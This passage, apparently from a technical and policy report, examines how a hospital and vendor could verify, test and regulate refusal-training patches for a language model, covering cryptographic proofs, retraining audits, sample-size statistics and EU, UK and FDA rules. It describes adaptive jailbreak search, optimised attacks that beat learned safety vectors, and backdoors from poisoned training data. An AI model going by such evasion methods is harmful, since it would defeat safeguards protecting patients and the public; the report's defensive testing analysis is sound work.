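| *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, on zkLLM | one run | 7 billion | 388 s | 2.4 s |
| Liang and colleagues | score on a 512-token sequence | 13 billion | 131 s | under 0.5 s |
| Solberg | a 4,096-token sequence | 32 billion | 92.5 s | 19 s |
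| Roy and colleagues | one adapter module | 70 billion | 47 s, plus 55 s of set-up | 1–2 s |
| Liao and colleagues | one training step on one example | 13 billion | 249 s, plus 554 s for commitments | 3.7 s |

The systems ran on different hardware, and Liang and colleagues' time covers only a model's main operations. Roy and colleagues' proof covers only the adapter, so it handled fewer than the 70 billion parameters listed in the fourth row. They describe the proof as confirming that an adapter is effective with its base model, but a harmful adapter would also pass if its multiplications were computed correctly.

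Anthropic's FlashProve handles the largest model so far. According to Solberg, it works on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. The proofs hide the weights and take up about 18.8 MB. By default, each proof checks only the most probable token after a window of 1,024 tokens. On an ordinary processor, even small models are slow to prove. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports a proving time of nearly nine minutes for GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019, on an input of 16 tokens.

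With Solberg's system, proving 320 replies of 4,096 tokens each would take about eight hours on one GPU and cost about $20. The proof would apply to a version of the model that computes only with whole numbers. For Qwen2.5-32B, this version agreed with the 16-bit model on the most probable next token at 86.3% of positions. The two versions' long answers to the same request would therefore usually differ at some point, and a request that the whole-number version refused might get an answer on the hospital's server. To avoid this mismatch, the hospital would have to run the whole-number version too.

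Liang and colleagues' proposed safety checks have a different limitation, which is that they don't show whether the model's own answer is safe. They score the probabilities that a model gives to a chosen text, such as a refusal, or apply a formula to its raw outputs. To show that the model's own answer is safe, the proof would also have to cover the judge that assesses the answer.

A proof is rarely worthwhile for the refusal patch. The hospital has both M and the patch, so anyone it trusts can rerun the test, and Solberg's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as the computation they prove. They also aren't zero-knowledge, though this doesn't matter for a model with public weights. A zero-knowledge proof would be more useful for the safer reference model, because the vendor could show how that model scored without sharing it.

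### Retraining the patch

An auditor can check where a patch came from by retraining it. The vendor supplies the base model, the training examples in their original order, the training program, the software versions, the settings and the random seed. The auditor compares the digests of these inputs with the signed provenance statement, runs the program, and compares the resulting vectors with the vendor's.

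Retraining a whole language model would usually cost far too much for a routine check, but training the toxicity patch for Llama-2-7B took only about 1.7 GPU-hours. Repeating that training would cost about $1.50 at the $0.89 an hour that Schnabl and colleagues paid for their GPU, or somewhat more if their GPU is slower than the one used to train the patch. The largest models with published safety prefixes have 13 billion parameters, so nobody has measured the cost for a much bigger one.

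Proving the training cryptographically would take far more computation. For Llama-2-7B, Liao and colleagues needed 232 seconds per step for commitments, plus between 122 seconds (the time for their smallest model) and 249 seconds (their largest) for proving. At that rate, one pass through the toxicity patch's 1,079 examples, with one example per step, would take four to six days. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, claim 17 to 31 seconds per step, even though their standard step uses 64 examples. They also claim to prove that training kept to declared limits on each data source. These figures need independent confirmation before a vendor relies on them. Both systems are for LoRA adapters and would need changes to handle a prefix.

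Even if everyone is honest, the retrained vectors may not match the vendor's exactly. Computers round their results, so the order of additions can matter. In 32-bit arithmetic,

- (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1
- 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) = 0

The second sum loses the 1 because −99,999,999 rounds to −100,000,000. A GPU splits long sums into parts, and Solberg notes that results change with the GPU program, the shape of the batch and the order of the additions. In training, each step starts from the numbers the previous step produced, so a tiny early difference can grow.

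The auditor can often get an exact match by using the same type of GPU and the same software, with settings that fix the order of operations. These settings may slow training, but that hardly matters for a two-hour job. If the digests match, the auditor knows that the declared data and program produce exactly these vectors.

If retraining doesn't reproduce the patch exactly, the auditor can train it several times, measure how much the results vary, and check whether the vendor's version falls within that range. A deliberate change small enough to look like rounding could still pass, as with quantised files. The hospital could instead install the auditor's copy once it had passed the release test. An insider's changes to the vendor's finished vectors would then not reach the hospital, but the hospital would have to trust the auditor's machines.

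Retraining doesn't catch poisoned examples in the declared data, because the auditor would train the same backdoor into the new copy. The training data also includes answers from the reference model, and an auditor without access to that model can't confirm that the answers were generated by it.

### What a given number of prompts can show

Suppose version 4 gives no unsafe answers to n dangerous requests, which the vendor drew independently from a large collection. If the true failure rate on that collection is p, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

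- p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Prompts, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% |
| 320 | 0.93% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Arif and colleagues used 320 requests in their main refusal test and 100 behaviours for each jailbreak, so the first two rows apply to their results. A failure rate of 0.93% would mean 93 unsafe answers per 10,000 similar requests.

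These bounds hold only if the prompts are independent and the judge is accurate. If the 320 prompts were 32 requests in ten near-identical wordings each, the bound would be closer to 9%. If the judge missed one unsafe answer in ten at random, the bound would rise only slightly, to about 1.04%. A judge that always misses a particular kind of harm is a much bigger problem, because adding more prompts doesn't help.

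Showing that a new version is no worse than the old one takes more prompts. Suppose version 3 gives unsafe answers to 1% of dangerous requests in English and version 4 to 2%. For an 80% chance of detecting this rise at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs about

- n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²
- n = 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001 ≈ 2,300 prompts

With 320 prompts for each version, the test would miss the rise more than four times in five.

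Giving both versions the same prompts can reduce the number needed, because the vendor then only has to look at the prompts on which the results differ. The reduction is largest when version 4 fails wherever version 3 did, plus on another 1% of prompts. Six new failures with no improvements would be statistically significant, and about 800 prompts give an 80% chance of seeing at least six. If the two versions fail on unrelated prompts, the vendor again needs about 2,300.

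Scores on small tests can also vary when the model has not changed. Schnabl and colleagues ran the same 4-bit model in three set-ups, and it scored 51.4%, 52.6% and 48.6% on 500 MMLU questions. They attribute such differences to random token sampling. A vendor that saw the same spread between two patches might conclude that one had damaged the model.

Testing many behaviours makes false alarms more likely. If a vendor checks 20 behaviours at the 5% significance level, a harmless patch has a 64% chance of failing at least one check if the checks are independent. Using a level of 0.25% for each behaviour reduces that chance to at most 5%, but detecting a rise from 1% to 2% then takes about 4,400 prompts per version.

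### Attackers who choose their prompts

Someone who wants to misuse the hospital's model will try a request, read the answer, and change the wording until something works, rather than draw requests at random. Suppose version 4 fails on one in a million of the possible wordings. A test of 320 wordings drawn at random has a 0.03% chance of finding a failure, while a program that tries a million has a 63% chance. The attacker can run that program unnoticed on their own copy of M and the patch.

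An attacker who uses the model's internals needs far fewer attempts. Chen and colleagues' five learned vectors, for example, stopped nearly all hand-written attacks but only about half of the computer-optimised ones. A failure rate measured on the hand-written attacks would have greatly understated the failure rate on the optimised ones.

A vendor should report attack tests separately, with the method used and the number of attempts per request. A successful attack proves that the patch can fail, but after an unsuccessful one, a better method or more attempts might still succeed.

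Vendors can also adapt to a test, sometimes without meaning to. If a vendor tries ten candidate patches on the same prompts and ships the one that scores highest, part of that score is luck. The final test needs prompts that nobody used for training or for choosing between candidates.

### A release test for version 4

A release test has to look for damage as well as improvement. The vendor runs M alone, M with version 3 and M with version 4 on the same prompts, using the build, template and settings in `target.json`. It decides the rules for passing beforehand. They might be:

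| What the test covers | Prompts | Rule for version 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Target harm: dangerous requests in Spanish | 600 | no unsafe answers, which gives an upper bound of 0.5% |
| Earlier fix: dangerous requests in English | 1,600 | unsafe answers at most 1 point above version 3 |
| Ordinary ability: MMLU | about 14,000 | accuracy at most 2 points below M alone |
| Harmless requests: drug doses, XSTest, OR-Bench | 1,500 | refusals at most 2 points above M alone |

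If other faults in M had been corrected, each would need its own row. The last row is meant to detect a patch that simply makes the model refuse too much.

In the last three rows, the whole 95% confidence interval for the change has to stay within the limit. A small test gives a wide interval, so the patch fails. Passing a patch whenever the test found no significant difference would reward the vendor for testing less, because a very small test rarely finds one. If version 4 is really no worse, it has about an 80% chance or better of passing each of these rows, assuming that version 3 answers 1% of the English requests unsafely and M alone refuses 4% of the harmless ones. Using the same prompts for every version usually raises these chances.

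If a vendor compares each version only with the one before it, small losses in safety can add up. With a limit of one percentage point per release, five releases that each stayed just under it could raise the share of unsafe answers by nearly five points. The vendor should also compare every release with a fixed baseline, such as the first version that contained the fix.

Without MMLU, the test needs 3,700 written answers from each of three set-ups. At 300 tokens per answer, Schnabl and colleagues' GPU would take about 4.6 hours and cost $4. Their protected machine would take three weeks, so a vendor would need faster protected hardware to attest the whole test.

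The hospital should then run a shorter test on its own server, because its system instruction, documents and conversations differ from those the vendor used. If version 4 wrongly refuses 5% of questions about drug doses, a test with 60 such questions has a 95% chance of producing at least one wrong refusal. Some of the dangerous requests should come at the end of a long conversation, because the software may have trimmed the prefix by then.

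### What a formal guarantee would have to say

A formal guarantee would be a mathematical proof about every input in a stated set. For safety preservation, it might say:

- For every input x in X, if H(M(x)) = 0, then H(M([P; x])) = 0

Here X is the set of inputs, P is the patch, and H is a rule that gives 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other. A similar statement, with version 3 in place of the unpatched model, would mean that version 4 undoes none of the earlier fixes.

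If X contains only the 320 test prompts and M always gives the same answer to the same input, running M on each prompt proves the statement. If X contains every 30-token input, there are too many to run, so the proof has to cover them all without trying each one.

H has to be an exact rule, such as "The answer never contains this password". A simple program that blocks the password can guarantee that rule without any analysis of the model. "The answer doesn't help anyone build a weapon" isn't exact, so the vendor could use a classifier such as LlamaGuard-3 as the rule, but the proof would then show only that the classifier wouldn't flag the answer.

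The proof has to define M as specific weights with a specific template and arithmetic, including the rounding. What it can establish also depends on how the server picks tokens. Ordinary sampling gives every token a probability above zero, so every possible text has a tiny chance of appearing, however harmful. Unless the server excludes improbable tokens, the proof can only limit the probability of a harmful answer, not rule one out.

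Engineers have proved strong guarantees for some ordinary software. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* describes two examples. seL4, the core of an operating system, has a computer-checked proof that its code, about 10,000 lines, meets its specification. CompCert, a compiler, has a proof that translating a program preserves its meaning. CompCert's guarantee resembles safety preservation, since both mean that a change leaves certain behaviour intact. But these projects took a great deal of work and required an exact definition of correct behaviour, which nobody has for a chatbot.

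Computer-checked proofs are also used in systems for verifying AI computations. *FlashProve-Next* has 19 modules of such proofs about its protocol. They help limit the chance that a cheating provider gets a false result accepted, but they don't address whether the model's answers are safe.

Proving something about a neural network's behaviour is much harder. One common method calculates the range of values that each part of the network can take. Suppose an input lies between 0.9 and 1.1, two neurons copy it, and a third subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always zero, but a program that tracks only the ranges gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2. Over many layers, such errors build up until the ranges are too wide to prove anything. More careful methods also track how the values are related, but they need much more computation. They have worked mainly on networks far smaller than a modern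 language model, for questions such as whether a slight change to an image can change its label. Nobody appears to have proved a useful statement about harmful answers for a whole model with billions of parameters.

Certified defences for language models often avoid this problem by proving something about a filter placed in front of the model. One method, erase-and-check, protects against strings of tokens added to the end of a dangerous request. To cover strings of up to 20 tokens, the filter checks the full prompt, then the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to 20. One of these 21 versions must be the original request, so if the filter flags that request on its own, it will also flag it with any such string added.

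This guarantee covers strings that nobody has tried, but not longer strings, reworded requests or requests that the filter would have missed anyway. It concerns only the filter, so it would hold whether or not the hospital had installed the patch. The filter has 21 chances to block a harmless question, so it is more likely to refuse a doctor asking about a drug dose.

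## Who must sign, test and answer for a patch

Version 4 of the refusal patch needs signatures, a release test and a test on the hospital's server, and no single party can supply them all. The vendor knows how it trained the patch but can't see the hospital's system instruction, documents or conversations. The hospital can see those but may have nobody who knows how to test a language model.

| Party | What it can sign | What it can test | What a bad or late patch costs it |
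|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | the patch, `target.json`, the lists of current versions, its own test results | every earlier fault, on the builds it supports | support work, a withdrawal, lost customers |
| Independent tester | results for a named patch and base model | the same faults, with prompts the vendor hasn't seen | its reputation |
| Distributor, such as a model hub | which account uploaded the files, and when | digests and file format | very little |
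| Deployer | which version it ran, and its own test results | its own template, documents and conversations | staff time, wrongful refusals, harm to patients |

Each party should sign only what it did or saw. A tester can sign a statement that version 4 gave no unsafe answers to 600 requests in Spanish on a named build of M. If the tester instead signed a statement that version 4 is "safe", the signature would still verify, but nobody could check the claim.

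If the vendor chooses and pays the tester, the tester has a reason to be lenient. Hospitals that run the same build could share the cost of testing instead. Computing time is cheap, so most of the expense would be in writing good prompts and checking the judge's ratings, and that work needs to be done only once for all of them. Each hospital would still have to test its own configuration.

Doctors complain as soon as a patch makes M refuse questions about drug doses, so the hospital's managers hear about the problem. If M tells someone how to make a poison, the victim may have no connection with the hospital, and the managers may never hear about it. A hospital that considers only the problems it hears about will be slow to install refusal patches and quick to remove them. This is a good reason for vendors or regulators to set deadlines for installing patches that fix the most dangerous faults.

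### Automatic installation

The main argument for installing patches automatically is speed. A released patch helps attackers find the fault it corrects, so waiting becomes riskier once the patch is out. Automatic installation also protects deployers with no one assigned to install patches.

The argument against automatic delivery is that the vendor hasn't tested the hospital's configuration. A patch that works well on the vendor's server might make the model refuse ordinary questions when the hospital's own documents are in the input. CrowdStrike's faulty update shows how quickly automatic delivery can spread a mistake.

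A simple calculation shows when waiting is worthwhile. Let h be the number of harmful answers per day that the patch would prevent and t the number of days the hospital spends testing. Let p be the chance that the patch is bad for this hospital, c the chance that the test detects the problem, and L the number of harmful answers a bad patch would cause before someone removed it. Waiting prevents more harm than it allows if

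- p × c × L > h × t

Suppose the fault causes two harmful answers a day and testing takes two days, so waiting allows four. If p is 5%, c is 80% and L is 50, testing prevents an average of two harmful answers, so the hospital should install the patch at once. If the fault causes only one harmful answer every four days, waiting allows an average of half a harmful answer, so the hospital should test first. Removing a bad patch quickly reduces L, which strengthens the case for automatic installation.

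EU law treats consumers and professional users differently. The *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), which covers the security of products that connect to a device or network, requires automatic security updates by default where applicable, but users must be able to postpone them or opt out. The act's preamble exempts components meant for use in other products. It also exempts products for professional networks, where an automatic update could interfere with operations. A hospital server would probably be exempt, but its vendor would still have to announce security updates and make them available without delay.

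The hospital can avoid much of this conflict by automating its own test. Its software could download and verify version 4, run 200 prompts on a spare server, and install the patch if the results met limits the hospital had already set. At the speed Schnabl and colleagues measured on an ordinary GPU, 200 answers of 300 tokens would take about five minutes. Staff would need to step in only if the patch failed the test, although an automated judge could miss problems that a doctor would notice.

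### Voluntary codes and binding laws

Three voluntary texts and two binding laws are the most relevant to patches in general. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary, as is the standard based on it, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). The third voluntary text is *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), a profile from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The two laws are the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and AI Act, but many of their duties don't apply yet.

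| Text | Binding | Authenticity | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Code | no | publish digests of model components | security tests before release and after major updates |
| ETSI standard | no | same as the UK Code | same as the UK Code |
| NIST profile | no | provide digests or signatures | retest models after retraining |
| Cyber Resilience Act | yes, mostly from 11 December 2027 | distribute updates securely | regular security tests |
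| AI Act, for high-risk systems | yes, from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | resist tampering by outsiders | accuracy and robustness, with a new assessment after a substantial modification |

The UK Code uses "shall" for requirements on anyone who chooses to follow it and "should" for recommendations. Under the Code, developers "shall" publish digests of the model components they release, so that others can verify the components. The Code doesn't require a signature, so a vendor could comply by listing an unsigned digest on its download page, which protects customers less well than a signed patch.

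The UK government only recommends new security tests after a major update, and it doesn't define "major". The vendor should treat each new version of a patch as major, even if the file is only a few megabytes, because a small prefix can affect any answer.

The Code places more demands on the system operator, its term for the party that runs the model. Operators shall test a system before deploying it, with the developer's support, and repeat evaluations of any released model they plan to use. They shall also tell users before updating a model, so a hospital that follows the Code shouldn't let a patch install automatically without telling them first. Developers should share their test results and offer early access to new versions. A hospital that adapts M, for instance by adding a medical adapter, counts as both a developer and an operator.

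ETSI repeats these provisions almost word for word. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any conflicting ones, but this doesn't oblige companies to follow it. The Estonian standards body's entry for the standard, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no associated EU directive or regulation, so following the standard probably doesn't create the legal presumption of compliance that following some other European standards does. A hospital could still make the standard binding on a vendor by writing it into their contract.

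NIST's profile also recommends that organisations verify the origin and integrity of model components they acquire, including adaptation layers, before using them. A safety prefix is similar enough to an adaptation layer for the same advice to make sense.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The act requires manufacturers to distribute security updates promptly and securely, normally free of charge, and to include advice for users. Where technically feasible, they must keep security fixes separate from new features. This would be harder for a vendor that trained one prefix to make a model both refuse dangerous requests and give friendlier answers. The act doesn't prescribe signatures, but without them a vendor would struggle to show that its delivery was secure. National authorities can fine a company that breaks the main requirements up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover,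 whichever is higher.

The testing duty concerns security. The act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. Under that definition, a fault that lets attackers plant instructions in the hospital's documents is probably a vulnerability, gender bias probably isn't, and a failure to refuse dangerous requests in Spanish could be argued either way.

It is also unclear whether a prefix alone counts as software, because the act defines software as computer code and the file contains only numbers. The vendor can avoid this problem by treating the patch as part of M. The act covers M only if the vendor supplies it commercially, and it excludes open-source software that the maker doesn't monetise. A model hub isn't a distributor merely because it hosts the files. The act also excludes medical devices, which have their own rules, but M probably doesn't become a medical device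 just because a hospital builds one with it.

Manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, with an early warning due within 24 hours. The preamble's example of a severe incident is an attacker inserting malicious code into the channel that delivers updates, so a manufacturer would probably have to report a malicious patch sent through its own update channel. It would have to report a bad patch issued by mistake only if the patch caused a vulnerability that someone was exploiting.

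The remaining duties apply to products first sold before 11 December 2027 only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them after that date. The European Union doesn't normally count a security update as a substantial modification if it reduces risk and leaves the product's purpose unchanged. A vendor could therefore issue patches for a 2026 model for years without having to follow the secure-delivery rules. An update that increases the security risk can be a substantial modification, so a patch that accidentally reopened an old vulnerability might make the full act apply to the model.

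### When a patch changes who is responsible under the AI Act

The AI Act's strictest rules are for high-risk systems. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the party that develops the system and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A system that sorts emergency patients by urgency is high-risk because the Act lists that use, while an assistant that helps hospital staff find internal policies probably isn't. AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device, is generally high-risk if the product needs an outside assessment.

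The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the July 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

A deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system in three situations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on the system.
- It makes a substantial modification, and the system remains high-risk.
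- It changes the purpose of another system in a way that makes that system high-risk.

A substantial modification is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the assessed purpose. ETSI says more loosely that operators can become providers if they change the system, but under the Act only some changes have this effect.

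Suppose the vendor sold the hospital a complete high-risk assistant and then supplied version 4 with instructions to install it. The most natural reading is that the vendor made the modification, so the hospital remains a deployer. If the hospital instead installed another company's patch against the vendor's instructions, and the patch made the assistant less compliant, the hospital could become the provider. A hospital that built the assistant itself from M and put it into use under its own name is already the provider, so it has to judge the effect of each patch.

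That judgement depends on test results. If the original assessment relied on M refusing dangerous requests, a patch that preserves those refusals may not matter legally, while one that weakens them could affect compliance. Both patches could have the same size, format and description, so the hospital has to test a patch to know which rules apply.

The Act has separate rules for providers of general-purpose models. European Commission guidelines from 2025 suggest that someone who modifies such a model becomes the provider of the modified model if the change uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A patch that takes two GPU-hours to train falls far below that threshold.

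### The FDA's predetermined change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve the limits and tests of future changes to a medical device in advance. The maker of a device normally needs a new FDA submission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which would be slow for an AI device that is retrained often. A law passed in December 2022 lets the maker submit a predetermined change control plan for review with the device. The maker can then make the planned changes without a separate submission for each one.

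FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) divides a plan into three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the planned changes and the limits on them. It also states whether the changes will be automatic and whether every device will receive the same ones.
- The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It sets the passing scores before the maker knows the results.
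- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change. It also considers how the changes might affect one another and what they would do together.

The plans are available through all three main approval routes: 510(k) for devices similar to one already on the market, De Novo for new types of low- or moderate-risk device, and premarket approval for the riskiest devices. The guidance is not binding, but the maker must follow a plan once the FDA has authorised it. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that a change needs a new submission if it falls outside the plan or fails the plan's tests. PolicyRisk adds in a summary of the law that the FDA can require new labels, performance checks and notice to the agency if the device doesn't work as intended.

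A similar plan for the refusal patch might let the vendor replace the 50 vectors for one named build of M. Each new version would have to pass the release test described earlier, with limits the vendor couldn't relax after seeing the results. The plan wouldn't cover a longer prefix, a different build or a second patch.

Setting limits beforehand would carry over well because it would stop a vendor from inventing excuses for a bad result. Assessing combined effects would also carry over well, since Arif and colleagues' stacked patches interfered with one another. The law often lets makers win clearance for a new device by comparing it with an existing one, but the official text published by govinfo allows comparison only with the version from before any planned changes. A vendor likewise avoids a gradual decline by comparing every patch with a fixed baseline.

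Other parts of the scheme fit safety patches badly. The law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, allows a plan only if "the device remains safe and effective without any change", but a vendor often issues a safety patch because the model isn't safe enough without it. A plan also covers changes the maker can predict, while an urgent patch may correct a fault nobody foresaw. The vendor could get its training and testing methods approved in advance but couldn't name every fault they would be used to fix.

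Many medical devices also have a narrow purpose and a measurable result, such as the share of tumours detected in scans. A general model can receive any question, so passing scores on chosen tests are much weaker evidence of its overall safety. The FDA reviews medical devices, but no regulator reviews patches for general-purpose models. If the vendor approved its own plan, customers would lose much of the benefit. An industry body or a group of hospitals could review the plan instead.

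### An authentic patch that reopens an old fault

Suppose version 4 corrects the Spanish fault, but M now complies with some dangerous requests in English that it refused under version 3. The vendor made an honest mistake, every signature and version check passes, and the hospital installs the patch.

The vendor met its duty under the UK Code if it published the correct digest and tested version 4 for security. If it tested only the Spanish requests, it ignored the spirit of the recommendation to test major updates as if they were new models. It could still argue that version 4 was a minor update, or that refusing dangerous requests isn't a security matter. It should also have given the hospital its test results, which would have shown that nobody had tested the English requests.

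Once the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act apply, the vendor will have to fix the fault without delay if the Act covers M and the fault counts as a vulnerability. If the vendor is the provider of a high-risk system under the AI Act, it will also have to manage the risk, report serious incidents and possibly have the system assessed again. In the United States, an FDA plan would matter only if the assistant were a regulated medical device. A plan that required tests of the English requests should have stopped the release of version 4.

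Under the UK Code, the hospital had to test its system before deployment but, less clearly, to repeat the tests for every patch. It should monitor M for unexpected behaviour and be able to restore a known good state. Returning to version 3 would bring back the Spanish fault, so neither version is entirely good. As the deployer of a high-risk system, the hospital would also have to follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If it had reason to think the system was dangerous, it would have to suspend its use and tell the provider.

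The model hub delivered the right file and has almost no duties concerning how the patch behaves. The UK government recommends independent security testers, but the Code gives them no duties of their own. If a tester missed the fault, its responsibility would depend mainly on its contract and ordinary negligence law.

A patient injured by one of M's answers might have a claim under the EU's new product liability directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Manufacturers are liable for damage caused by a defective product even if they weren't at fault, and missing security updates can make a product defective. The directive's preamble makes an exception when installing an update is outside the manufacturer's control, such as when the owner doesn't install it. If the hospital delayed version 4 for two weeks and someone exploited the Spanish fault, the vendor would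 have a good defence. The hospital's liability for waiting would depend on national law, because the directive doesn't settle it.

None of these texts specifically requires a vendor to retest every earlier fix before releasing a patch. They don't specify how many prompts to test or how much loss of protection is acceptable, or require signed test results that name the exact patch and base model. The hospital can ask for all of this in its contract, and the European Union expressly allows buyers to set stricter security requirements than those in the Cyber Resilience Act. The contract should also say how quickly the hospital must install an urgent patch and who pays if the patch causes harm. For high-risk systems, the AI Act will require a written agreement between the provider and the suppliers of its components, but it leaves the choice of tests to them.
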